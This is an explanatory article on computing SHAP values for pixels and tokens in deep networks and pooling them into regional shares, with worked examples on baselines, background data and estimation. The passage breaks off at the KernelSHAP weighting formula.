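# Pooling SHAP values of pixels and tokens into regional shares in deep networks

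## What a SHAP value of a pixel or token measures

A SHAP value measures how much one part of an input contributed to a model's output for that input. The name is short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and the arithmetic comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how players can divide what they win together. For a deep network that processes images, the parts are usually pixels or small square patches. For a language model, they are tokens, which are words or word fragments. Researchers often add up the values of all the pixels in a tumour, or of all the tokens in a paragraph, and report the sum as that region's share of the prediction. The interpretation of this share depends on what the individual values mean.

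### The score as a game

A SHAP calculation explains one number, but an image classifier produces a score for every label and a language model produces one for every candidate next token, so the analyst has to choose a score. SHAP values for the "pneumonia" score of an X-ray don't explain its "healthy" score. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit of one chosen class, which is the raw score before the network turns its scores into probabilities.

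The pixels, patches or tokens are the players. A coalition is a set S of players that keep their own content while the analyst makes all the others absent, for example by painting them black. The value function v(S) is the network's score on that partly blanked input minus its score with everything absent. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) sets up the game for a deep network this way. So v is 0 when no players are present, and when all n are present, v is the total to divide among them. If a network scores 3 on the fully blanked image and 12 on the real one, the total to divide is 9, and the other 3 is not assigned to any player. It is hard to decide what should replace an absent pixel, because a black patch is also a picture of something, but the arithmetic below is the same for any choice.

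Take an image with three patches. Region A consists of patches a1 and a2, and region B consists of the single patch b. The score gains 2 if a1 is present, 1 if b is present, and 6 more only if all three are. Written out for every coalition:

- v(nothing) = 0
- v(a1) = 2, v(a2) = 0, v(b) = 1
- v(a1, a2) = 2, v(a1, b) = 3, v(a2, b) = 1
- v(a1, a2, b) = 9

The obvious way to measure how much of the 9 belongs to a1 is to blank it out, which drops the score from 9 to 1, a loss of 8. The same test gives a loss of 6 for a2 and 7 for b. The three losses add up to 21, more than twice the 9 to be divided, because each one includes the joint 6. Revealing each patch alone on a blank image gives gains of 2, 0 and 1, which add up to only 3 because no single patch produces the joint 6.

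Removing one input at a time can also miss an effect completely. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate this with the expression "1 OR 1". The answer is still 1 when either input is hidden, so both look irrelevant, even though nothing else produced the answer. Similarly, hiding either dog in a photograph of two dogs may barely change a classifier's score for "dog".

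### Averaging over orders

Shapley's solution is to add the players one at a time, record how much the score changes as each arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. In Shapley (1967), *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, the description is a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Three patches can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Change when a1 arrives | Change when a2 arrives | Change when b arrives |
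|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, b | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| a1, b, a2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| a2, a1, b | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| a2, b, a1 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| b, a1, a2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| b, a2, a1 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **4** | **2** | **3** |

The joint 6 is credited to the patch added last, because that patch completes the set. Each patch is last in two of the six orders, so its average credit from the joint 6 is a third of it, or 2. The three patches' SHAP values are 4, 2 and 3, which add up to 9. Region A's pooled value is the sum over its patches, 4 + 2 = 6, and its pooled share is 6/9, or 67%.

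The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same coalition precedes the player. For player i among n players:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the change from adding i to S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. There are |S|! ways to arrange the players before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after, out of n! orders. For a1, the four coalitions are the empty coalition, a2, b, and a2 with b. Their weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the changes are 2, 2, 2 and 8. The weighted sum is 4, as in the table.

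### Four properties

The case for averaging over orders rests on four properties and on a theorem that no other rule has all of them.

Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, means that the players' values add up to the value of the full set. Percentages depend on this property because it fixes the total. Symmetry means that two players receive equal values if they make the same change to the score of every coalition that contains neither of them. A null player, one whose arrival never changes the score, receives 0.

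The fourth property, additivity, is that if one value function is the sum of two others over the same players, each player's value is the sum of its values for the two. So if an ensemble adds the scores of two networks, an analyst can explain each network separately and add the results. Similarly, the values for the gap between two logits are the differences between the values for each logit. Because additivity is about adding scores, it does not imply that a region entering the game as one player would receive the sum of its pixels' values.

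Shapley's own list of axioms was shorter but had the same content. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives three axioms, including an efficiency condition that also covers null players.

Researchers disagree about how much the theorem is worth for explaining networks. It takes v as given, but a network does not come with a v, so someone has to decide what "absent" means. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) find several incompatible decisions in the literature, each producing something called a Shapley value. In their view, this multiplicity makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That seems too strong, since the theorem does settle how to divide the total once v is fixed. But their underlying point holds, because the four properties are guarantees about v and carry over to the network only as far as v represents it well.

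### Dividends

The same values can also be calculated from dividends, which show more clearly what the values contain. The dividend of a set of players is the part of the score that appears only when all its members are present. Starting with the smallest sets, we calculate each dividend as the set's v minus the dividends of all the smaller sets within it. Dehez (2015) recounts in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* that John Harsanyi introduced the idea in 1959 and showed that dividing each dividend equally among the set's members produces the Shapley value.

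In the example, the single patches have dividends of 2 for a1, 0 for a2 and 1 for b. Each pair has a dividend of 0, because no two patches achieve anything together that they do not achieve separately. The set of all three has 9 − 2 − 0 − 1 = 6. The rule is then

φ(i) = the sum, over every set S that contains i, of the dividend of S divided by |S|

which gives a1 its own 2 plus a third of 6, making 4. Patch a2 gets 0 + 2 = 2 and patch b gets 1 + 2 = 3.

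Chen and colleagues describe a dividend in a network as an AND relationship. Their toy case is a face detector that has learned a pattern of eye, nose and mouth. The pattern adds to the score for "face" when all three patches are visible, and masking any one of them removes that contribution. Words can form such patterns too. In the phrase "not bad", the two words together can push a sentiment score in a direction that neither word does alone.

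The dividends also explain why only one rule satisfies the four properties. Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which starts with a game that has value 1 when every member of some set T is present and 0 otherwise. Everyone outside T is a null player and gets 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal amounts, and by completeness those amounts add up to 1, so each member gets 1/|T|. Any value function is a sum of such games, each multiplied by the dividend of its set, so additivity determines the values for the whole.

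Dividends can be negative, usually because inputs are redundant. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's "1 OR 1" example, the chance that the result is 1 is 3/4 when neither input is known. Knowing either input raises the chance to 1, a gain of 1/4, and knowing both adds nothing more. So each input has a dividend of 1/4 and the pair has −1/4. Splitting the pair's dividend equally leaves each input with 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, which corrects the absurd result of the one-at-a-time test. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through all six orders of a larger game, in which three players are worth 7, 11 and 14 alone but only 25 together, and arrives at values of 32/6, 50/6 and 68/6. Dividends give the same values when the −2 for the second and third players as a pair and the −5 for all three are shared equally among the players involved.

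Štrumbelj and Kononenko justify dividing a set's joint effect equally among its members by arguing that they are equally responsible for it, since the effect would not exist if any one of them were missing. That is reasonable as a convention, but nothing in the network corresponds to the division. The 6 in the example appears in full or not at all, and no part of the computation assigns 2 of it to patch a2.

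Three players have seven dividends but only three SHAP values, so different networks can produce identical values. Suppose a second network adds 4 for a1, 2 for a2 and 3 for b, with no joint effect. Its SHAP values are also 4, 2 and 3, but blanking a1 lowers its score by 4 and the first network's by 8. A SHAP value of 4 therefore does not predict how much the score will fall when the patch is removed. The value is the patch's own effect plus an equal share of every joint effect it takes part in, and the sum does not show how much comes from each. Region A's 6, for instance, consists of 2 that it produces on its own and 4 from the joint effect of 6, because it contains two of the three patches.

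### From Shapley to SHAP

Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953, as an answer to what a player may reasonably expect from a game. He had economic applications in mind. One of his 1967 examples divides a corn harvest between a landlord, who has a field but does not work it, and peasants who have only their labour.

Statisticians were among the first to apply the Shapley value to models. According to Sundararajan and Najmi's chronology, early work divided a regression's goodness of fit, which is measured over a whole dataset, among its variables. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead explained single predictions. Their first method, in 2009, retrained the classifier on every subset of the inputs. Their 2010 version used a single trained classifier and averaged its predictions over possible values of the missing inputs. Datta, Sen and Zick's *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input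 Influence* (2016) used Shapley values, among other measures, to audit automated decisions about people, such as hiring and predictive policing.

Lundberg and Lee introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They noticed that six existing explanation methods had the same form, a starting score plus one number for each input that is present. Three of the six already used Shapley's equations. The others were LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through a network. Lundberg and Lee proved that within this form only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The first is completeness, which they call local accuracy. The second is that an input already missing from the original gets a value of zero. The third, consistency, is that an input's value must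 not fall if the model changes so that the input's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other inputs are present.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in small cases. In one, a sickness score was 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the SHAP values are 1 and 1. Over the whole study, people's answers agreed with SHAP much better than with LIME or DeepLIFT. A case with two symptoms is weak evidence about thousands of pixels, but the same paper also applied the method to images, using 50,000 samples to explain pixel by pixel why a network classified a handwritten digit as an 8 and not a 3.

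Lundberg and Lee's definition of a SHAP value also fixes the value function, with v(S) coming from the average prediction given what is known about the inputs in S. People now commonly use the term more loosely, for any Shapley value, or an estimate of one, for a model's prediction on a single input.

### Why people pool

An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels. If the score to divide among them is 9, the average pixel receives about 0.00018. Few people want to know about a single pixel or token; their questions are about larger units such as organs, objects and sentences. A radiologist asks whether the network relied on the lung or on the hospital's label in the corner of the scan. Someone checking a chatbot asks whether an answer came from the user's question or from a document that the software pasted in above it.

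A better reason than convenience for pooling pixels is that a set of inputs can have a large influence on a decision when no single input in it does. Datta and colleagues wanted measures for sets of inputs for this reason, and they give age and income together as an example. Pixels are an extreme case, because a network rarely depends on any one of them but may depend heavily on the few thousand that show a heart.

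If regions partition an image, their pooled values add up to the same total as the pixel values, because SHAP values satisfy completeness. This does not establish what each region's pooled value means. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Union Shapley Value*, call the plain sum a straightforward way to extend the Shapley value to groups, but object that it ignores how the members depend on one another. The sum can differ from the region's merged value, which is the Shapley value of the region when it is treated as a single player.

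Getting a defensible regional share from a network takes six steps, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. Choose what replaces an absent pixel or token. This fixes the value function, and with it the total.
2. Estimate the values. With 50,176 pixels the number of coalitions has more than 15,000 digits, so exact calculation from the formula is out of the question.
3. Pool the values within each region, and decide what to do with the negative ones.
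4. Check whether the pooled total agrees with the value of the region as a whole.
5. Where it does not, or where the question was about whole regions from the start, make the regions the players and measure their joint effects directly.
6. Test the result against the model, by changing the region and watching what the output does.

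## Choosing what replaces an absent pixel or token

A trained image classifier has a fixed set of input slots that must each hold a number, so it cannot run on an image with a pixel missing. To calculate v(S), the analyst has to fill the absent players' slots with a substitute, and every SHAP value then measures the effect of the real content compared with that substitute. The substitute can be a baseline, which is a single reference input such as a black image, or background data, a set of reference inputs to average over. Language models accept prompts of different lengths, so an analyst can delete a token instead, but the shorter prompt is a new input with its own meaning.

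Suppose a network's score is the brightness of region A plus that of region B, where black is 0 and white is 1. In one image, A has brightness 0.9 and B has 0.1. The two regions have no joint effect, so the SHAP value of each is its brightness minus the brightness of its replacement.

| Baseline | Value of A | Value of B | Total | Absolute shares, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 90% / 10% |
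| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 50% / 50% |
| White (1) | −0.1 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 10% / 90% |

A region's absolute share is the magnitude of its value divided by the sum of all the regions' magnitudes. If we keep the signs, shares are undefined for the mid-grey row because its values sum to zero.

The network and the image are the same in every row, and every row is correct. Measured against black, A accounts for most of what makes this image bright, and measured against white, B accounts for most of what keeps it from being brighter. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) gives the rule for any linear model: an input contributes its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. The familiar formula, weight times value, assumes a baseline of zero.

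Some explanation methods have an implicit baseline that the user never chooses. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives the example of multiplying each input by the network's gradient, which amounts to a comparison with an input of zeros. The meaning of zero depends on how the data were prepared. If climate scientists have subtracted the long-term average from each temperature, zero represents the normal climate. Many image pipelines subtract an average colour before passing the image to the network, so an array of zeros at that point represents a mid-tone, not black. It is easy to describe this baseline as black by mistake when writing a paper.

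### One prediction against four baselines

Mamalakis and colleagues also measured the effect in a trained network. The network takes a 10,512-pixel map of one year's average surface temperatures from one of 80 runs of a climate model. It estimates that year's global temperature averaged over all the runs, and this averaging removes most of the random variation of any single run. On ten runs held out from training, its average error was about 0.07 °C.

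The team explained one prediction, 15.4 °C for the year 2022, against four baselines, using Deep SHAP and integrated gradients. Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values by calculating them for small parts of the network and passing them backwards. Integrated gradients adds up the network's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Both methods satisfy completeness, so the values had to add up to the difference between 15.4 °C and the network's output for the baseline.

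| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Total to divide | Where the largest values lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | almost 0 °C | 15.4 °C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

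With a baseline of zeros, the attribution map explains why the Earth is not at freezing point, and much of the attribution goes to the tropics. If the baseline is the temperatures of 1850–1880, the map explains the century and a half of warming since then, so many tropical areas stop mattering and the Himalayas become important. The tropics' regional share would therefore be large or small depending on the baseline, and Mamalakis and colleagues complain that papers in their field typically don't discuss this choice.

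Deep SHAP and integrated gradients gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline, so the differences between the rows come from the baseline. The two methods may not agree as closely in larger networks, since this one had only 13 hidden neurons and a nearly linear task. The maps will still depend on the baseline in larger networks, because this dependence appears even in the two-region example.

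### Replacements for pixels

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) is the standard catalogue of image baselines. It uses integrated gradients, whose theory comes from a version of the Shapley value for continuous quantities, but most of the weaknesses it describes also apply to SHAP values.

Black is the traditional choice. Its main flaw is that pixels that are already black always get 0, because replacing black with black never changes the score and so makes the pixel a null player. In a photograph of a killer whale used by Sturmfels and colleagues, the black parts of the whale got no credit for the label "killer whale". Every constant colour has the same problem in regions of that colour. A constant can also have an unintended meaning. They give the example of a medical model in which zero stands for a missing blood-sugar reading,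 although a real reading of zero would be fatal.

Replacing absent pixels with the average colour, or with the average of the training images, moves the blind spot to the mid-tones. The average is less extreme than black, but the training data may still contain no flat grey patches with sharp edges.

Blurring the image removes detail but keeps broad shapes and colours. A patch of clear sky looks much the same after blurring, so its SHAP values are small, while fur or foliage changes a great deal. A blurred baseline therefore tends to raise the shares of textured regions. A large object may also remain recognisable after a light blur, in which case the blur has not fully removed it from the network's input.

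Replacing absent pixels with random noise avoids the problem of a fixed color, which denies credit to any pixel that already matches it. A single noise image will still match some pixels by chance and deny them credit, so the attributions should be averaged over many noise images. The network must then score images that are partly noise, and its training does not ensure that those scores are sensible.

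Sturmfels and colleagues also tried the "maximum distance" image, which sets each pixel to the end of the brightness range farther from its real value. No pixel can match its replacement, but the result is close to a negative of the original, so it still contains much of the information that is supposed to be absent.

Inpainting uses a second, generative model to fill in the absent pixels with plausible content. The images look natural, but the SHAP values depend on both models. If a dog's head is removed but its body is still visible, a good inpainting model may paint the head back in, and the head will seem to matter little.

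The last option is to copy the absent pixels from background data, usually training images, and average the model's output over many such copies. The composite image is often unrealistic even though each copied patch is realistic, as when a piece of kitchen appears in the middle of a dog. A copied patch can also contain evidence for the label, such as part of another dog.

To compare some of these options, Sturmfels and colleagues calculated pixel attributions for 1,000 images that the Inception V4 classifier had labelled correctly. They then removed the highest-ranked pixels and recorded how far the score for the correct label fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well when the test also removed pixels by blurring, which suggests that baselines score better when they resemble the test's method of removing pixels. When the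 researchers instead removed a box around the centre of each attribution map, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random maps. They reached no conclusion about which baseline is best. The experiment covered one classifier from the 2010s, but later work has not found a baseline that is best in all cases either.

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single best baseline is hard to find. It explains networks that predict physical fields, such as the flow of a fluid through a porous material, from values on a grid. It compares two baselines on the same problems, zero and the average of the individual input. In the flow problem the input is permeability, so setting an absent cell to zero makes it a solid block that no fluid can cross. With the zero baseline, credit went mainly to cells near the point of interest, which control the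 flow into it. With the average, fluid could pass everywhere, and cells across the whole field received credit.

On grids of 1,024 cells, the median correlation between the two maps of the same input was −0.24 for the flow problem and −0.02 for a second problem, the diffusion and sorption of a substance. Both maps nevertheless scored well on faithfulness, which measures how closely the summed values of the cells present match the actual change in the output, here over 10,000 random coalitions. A perfect match scores 1. The OperatorSHAP estimates had median scores of 0.950 with zeros and 0.985 with averages on the flow problem, and 0.994 and 0.915 on the diffusion and sorption problem. Stiller and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline has no meaningful influence on faithfulness, although the maps differ greatly.

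These results are consistent because each score measures how well a set of values summarises the value function built with the same baseline. A high score therefore cannot show that zero permeability was a sensible meaning for "absent".

### Looking for a neutral baseline

Mamalakis and colleagues argue that classification requires less choice of baseline than regression. A classifier's labels already supply the comparison, such as pneumonia versus healthy, so one baseline that contains no information about any label should be enough. This is a reasonable aim, and an analyst can check whether a baseline meets it by running the network on that baseline. A black image that gets a high score for "healthy", for example, is not neutral.

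A network usually has many neutral inputs. With two labels, they make up the decision boundary, the set of inputs for which the network gives both labels equal probability. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, point out that different neutral baselines can produce very different maps. They add that the baseline should lie within the range of realistic data and be the nearest such boundary point to the input.

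Their search for boundary points starts from an input and checks which of the two labels has the lower probability. It steps towards a randomly chosen example of that label, with larger steps when the network is more confident, and repeats until the two probabilities are equal. The analyst then picks the point nearest to the input from those the search finds.

Morasso and colleagues tested this with integrated gradients on synthetic data only, including 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information. Their preferred baseline gave every pixel a positive attribution, whereas a random baseline gave a mixture of signs. They count this as an advantage because it makes the signs easy to interpret. But the attributions are positive largely because the shortest line from a boundary to an input runs in the direction of rising probability, so each pixel's change along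 the line tends to count in favour of the label. In a real image, some regions do count against the label, and a baseline that makes every attribution positive would hide them.

Using the nearest boundary point as the replacement also changes what the shares measure. Most of that point may match the input, and matching pixels get 0. The resulting share describes what moves the network from undecided to its decision, which can be a small part of what produces the score. The guidelines are useful when someone asks what would have to change for the network to become undecided, but the evidence doesn't support them as a general rule for photographs or scans.

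### Replacements for tokens

Deleting a token is the simplest way to make it absent from a prompt, but this shifts the positions of later tokens, and the remaining tokens may form a different statement. For example, deleting "not" from "not bad" leaves "bad". The model scores this as a complete phrase, whereas the analyst wanted the score for "bad" with an unknown word before it.

A mask token is a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. It suits models trained to fill in blanks, because it appeared constantly in their training. Most chatbots were trained to predict the next token instead, so the symbol is either missing from their vocabulary or was rare or absent in their training. Padding, the filler that brings texts in a batch to the same length, has a similar problem, because training software normally hides it from the model and the model never learns to process it. An analyst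 can also use another language model to generate plausible substitute words, which is the text version of inpainting and has the same drawbacks.

Blocked attention removes a token inside the model, without putting a substitute in the text. Most current language models are transformers, in which each token's internal representation draws on other tokens through a step called attention. The analyst stops all other tokens from drawing on the absent one, whose position usually stays empty. The method requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services rarely provide.

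Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, compared six replacements in a model that takes an image and a question, using 100 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. They replaced all the image's tokens, kept the question, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities and those it gives with no image. This divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They also calculated SHAP values from 1,000 coalitions per question and combined them into a bias score, which rises when the text pulls the answer towards the one the model would give without the image.

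| Replacement for absent image tokens | Divergence from the answer without an image | Average bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attention | 0.37 | −0.330 |
| Average embedding of image tokens | 1.38 | −0.608 |
| Embedding of the padding token | 1.45 | −0.439 |
| Tokens of a black image | 2.72 | −0.570 |
| Tokens of a blurred image | 3.14 | −0.363 |
| Tokens of a grey image | 3.27 | −0.426 |

Blocked attention came closest to a true absence by a wide margin, and black, grey and blurred images were the furthest from it. This makes sense for the questions asked, because a black picture is evidence that no dog is present, whereas a missing picture is not evidence either way.

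The test removed all the image tokens at once, but most coalitions in a SHAP calculation keep some of them, so the test does not show how each replacement behaves when only part of the image is removed. It is still good evidence for blocking attention when the analyst can do so and the question is about having no image.

The ranking of the 100 questions by bias score hardly depended on the replacement, with a rank correlation of at least 0.947 between blocked attention and every alternative. But the average score ranged from −0.330 to −0.608. The ranking is enough for Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, who mainly need to know which answers rely more on text than others. A claim that text accounts for a certain percentage of one answer depends on the scores themselves, which changed with the replacement.

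Every coalition in their set-up included the instruction to answer only yes or no and the hidden markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. These tokens are not players, so they get no value, and their effect is part of the reference score. Someone who makes the instruction a player will get a different total and different shares for the same prompt.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

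With background data there is a further choice, which is whether the replacement should take account of what is still present. Marginal replacement draws the absent parts independently of the parts present, for example by copying them from a random training image. Conditional replacement draws them to fit, so if the visible half of a scan shows an elderly patient's brain, the other half comes from elderly brains too. Write f for the network's score, x for the input, b for a background input and X for a random input from the data. The value functions are then:

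- Single baseline: v(S) = f(S from x, the rest from the baseline) − f(baseline)
- Marginal: v(S) = average over b of f(S from x, the rest from b) − average over b of f(b)
- Conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over inputs X that agree with x on S − average of f(X) over all inputs

Sundararajan and Najmi define a pixel's marginal SHAP value as the expected value of its single-baseline SHAP values over randomly drawn baselines. An analyst can therefore calculate a region's pooled value against each background image separately and look at the spread before averaging.

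According to Sarpong and Commey, marginal and conditional replacement agree only if the inputs are independent of one another, which neighbouring pixels or words almost never are. For example, suppose pixel L belongs to the hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray and pixel P to the lung. Each is 1 for half the patients and 0 for the rest, and the two always match because one hospital takes all the severe cases. The network's score equals L. For a patient with L = 1 and P = 1, the score is 1 and the average score is 0.5, so the total to divide between the two pixels is 0.5.

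With marginal replacement, P never affects the score. L gets 0.5 and P gets 0, so the label's share is 100%. Conditional replacement takes into account that P = 1 implies L = 1, so revealing P alone also raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. Whichever pixel is revealed first gets the whole 0.5, so each averages 0.25. The lung's share is then 50%, even though the network doesn't use the lung.

People who want explanations to be "true to the model" regard that as an error. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate it with a score of y² and data that also contain an input x, which the score never uses. Nearly all cases have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, but the case to explain has x = 5 and y = 5. The total to divide is 25 − 2.5 = 22.5, and conditional replacement gives x half of it. They found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, where conditional SHAP values were not zero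 for the seven of ten measurements that the model ignored. In a discrimination audit, this could make a model seem to use a characteristic that it ignores.

They also object that conditional values are unstable when data are sparse. If no other case in the data shares any of the input's exact values, revealing any one value identifies the case completely. The first input revealed therefore gets the whole total, and averaging over orderings gives every input the same value, whatever the model does. Accepting near matches avoids this, but the values then depend on how close a match must be. The problem is acute for images, because hardly any coalition of more than a few pixels has an exact match in the training set. In practice conditional replacement needs a generative model, so Stiller and colleagues decided against it.

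The case for being "true to the data" starts from the unrealistic inputs that marginal replacement creates, such as half of one patient's chest joined to half of another's. A network trained on real scans has learned nothing that determines its score for such a composite. If the score falls when part of a scan is absent, the cause may be the lost evidence or the oddness of the composite. The article by Sturmfels and colleagues repeats this objection from critics of pixel-removal tests. Conditional replacement avoids it in principle because it averages only over realistic inputs.

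There is also a scientific argument for conditional values. Suppose two brain areas shrink together in a disease and a network relies on only one of them. Marginal values give all the credit to that area, even though an equally accurate network might rely on the other. A researcher who wants to find where signs of the disease appear needs to know about both areas, and conditional values divide the credit between them.

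The choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on the claim being made. Marginal replacement or a single baseline is better for claiming that a particular network relied on a region, because conditional replacement moves credit between regions whenever their contents are correlated. Both options can still give the network strange inputs, which is a reason to check the result with a second kind of replacement. Conditional replacement suits claims about which regions carry information related to the score, but reports of its values should not say that the network used a region. Inpainting is a form of conditional replacement, though people often choose it just because the pictures look natural.

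### How much background data, and which

The SHAP documentation suggests using a random sample of 100 training cases as background. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested whether this is enough in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*. They trained a small network to predict deaths in intensive care from measurements such as age, heart rate and blood pressure. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 random backgrounds, calculated Deep SHAP values with each, and compared the results.

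With 100 background cases, the values varied considerably from draw to draw. The variance for age, summed over patients, was 153 with 100 cases, 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. Agreement between draws on the order of the variables, scored so that 1 is perfect, rose from 0.432 with 100 cases to 0.644 with 1,000. The exact order still varied with 1,000 cases, although the most and least important variables were more stable than those in between. A looser measure, agreement on which quarter of the ranking each variable fell in, was already 0.868 with 100 cases.

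The experiment used one table of medical data and no images, so its numbers do not transfer to pixels. The general pattern should, because a background is a sample and averages over larger samples vary less. Computing time rises in proportion to the number of background inputs, so people who work with large images are tempted to use very few. One study that pooled SHAP values over brain areas used six background scans. Yuan and colleagues recommend timing a pilot run with a small background and then using as many cases as computing resources allow. Repeating the whole calculation with a newly drawn background is also worthwhile, since the difference between a region's two shares shows how much the sample matters.

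A larger background sample only makes the comparison with its source population more precise. In the intensive-care data about 9% of patients died, so a random background consists mostly of survivors, and the SHAP values explain how a patient differs from a typical survivor. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) describes background data as prior information about the population and proposes balancing its classes. For a disease classifier, a balanced background moves the reference score towards the middle. This is sensible for explaining why the network favoured one label over the other, but less so for explaining why a patient's risk is above average.

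Another approach is to match the background to the case. To explain each unusual reading of electricity use, Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, selected the 100 most similar training cases as background, giving more weight to the inputs that mattered most overall. Compared with random backgrounds, this reduced the variability of the explanations by about 38% on average across several datasets. Some of that reduction is expected, because 100 similar cases differ less among themselves than 100 random ones. Matching also changes the question from why a reading is unusual to why it differs from readings in similar circumstances. An energy manager may want to know that, but lower variability alone doesn't make it the right comparison.

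Because the make-up of the background matters so much, a selectively chosen background can shrink a feature's value.

### From a question to a range

It is safest to choose the comparison before looking at any maps, by completing the question "why did the network give this score rather than …?" If a radiologist asks why a network called a scan pneumonia rather than healthy, the natural background is a set of healthy scans from the same hospital and type of machine. If someone asks how much a pasted document affected a chatbot's answer, the comparison is with the same prompt without the document. Deleting the document or blocking attention to it comes closer to that than replacing it with mask tokens.

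The next step is to run the network on the reference inputs. The SHAP values add up to the input's score minus the average score of these references, so a surprising average, such as a confident diagnosis for a black image, is a reason to choose different references. It also helps to compare the region with its replacement by eye, because a dark region against a black baseline will have a small share however the network uses it.

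Usually more than one replacement is defensible. The analyst should then calculate the regional share under two or three different kinds, such as healthy scans, a blurred copy and the average scan, keeping everything else unchanged. If the lungs' absolute pooled shares are 62%, 71% and 55%, the analyst should report "55% to 71%, depending on the replacement", with the share and the reference score for each. An average of the three would be harder to interpret because it would mix answers to slightly different questions.

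A wide range is also informative. In the brightness example, region A's share runs from 10% to 90%, so any statement about that share is meaningless unless the analyst says what the image is being compared with. In other cases, the regions keep the same order even though their percentages change. If the lungs have the largest share under every defensible replacement, the analyst can report that they rank first without committing to an exact percentage.

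## Estimating values for thousands of pixels or tokens

Once the analyst has chosen a replacement, every SHAP value is exactly defined, but computing it requires the score of every coalition, and each extra player doubles the number of coalitions. A network that scores 1,000 partly blanked images per second would take 17 minutes for 20 players, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40. Exact computation is therefore infeasible for a photograph with 50,176 pixels or a prompt of a few hundred tokens.

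Some models have a structure that makes fast exact algorithms possible, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) gives decision trees as an example. HarsanyiNet makes fast exact computation possible for deep networks, but Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues point out that it requires changes to the architecture, so it can't explain an existing network. For ordinary networks, people have to estimate the values. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) reviewed 24 algorithms and sorted them into two families. Model-agnostic methods use only the network's scores, but they rely on random samples, so their estimates vary from run to run. Model-specific methods are much faster because they use the network's inner workings, but they require extra assumptions.

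### Random orders

For each player, the simplest estimator averages the change in the network's output when that player is added, using a random sample of orders instead of all of them. With n players, each order takes n + 1 runs of the network, one with every player absent and one after each player is added.

In the three-patch example from the first section, the order a1, a2, b gives changes of 2, 0 and 7, so region A gets 2 instead of its true value of 6. Across the six possible orders, A gets 2 twice and 8 four times, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The average of 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.28, or about 3 percentage points on A's 67% share of the total of 9. Halving that error takes four times as many orders.

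The changes within any order add up to 9, so the estimates satisfy completeness after a single order, even though they are still nearly useless.

The errors of a1 and a2 partly cancel because only one patch can be added last and receive the joint 6. If the errors were independent, A's standard deviation per order would be 4, not 2.8. It is best to save each region's sum for every order and calculate the standard error from those sums, because this accounts for the cancellation.

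Running each order backwards as well is a simple way to make the estimates more precise. In the example, the average of an order and its reverse has a standard deviation of 1.4 for region A, compared with 2.0 for the average of two unrelated orders. Large images still require many runs, since one order of 50,176 pixels takes 50,177 runs and 100 orders take about five million.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP treats the SHAP values as unknown coefficients in a regression. It looks for n numbers such that, for each coalition S, the numbers of its members add up to roughly v(S). Lundberg and Lee proved that the best-fitting numbers are the Shapley values if the squared error for each coalition has this weight:

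weight(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

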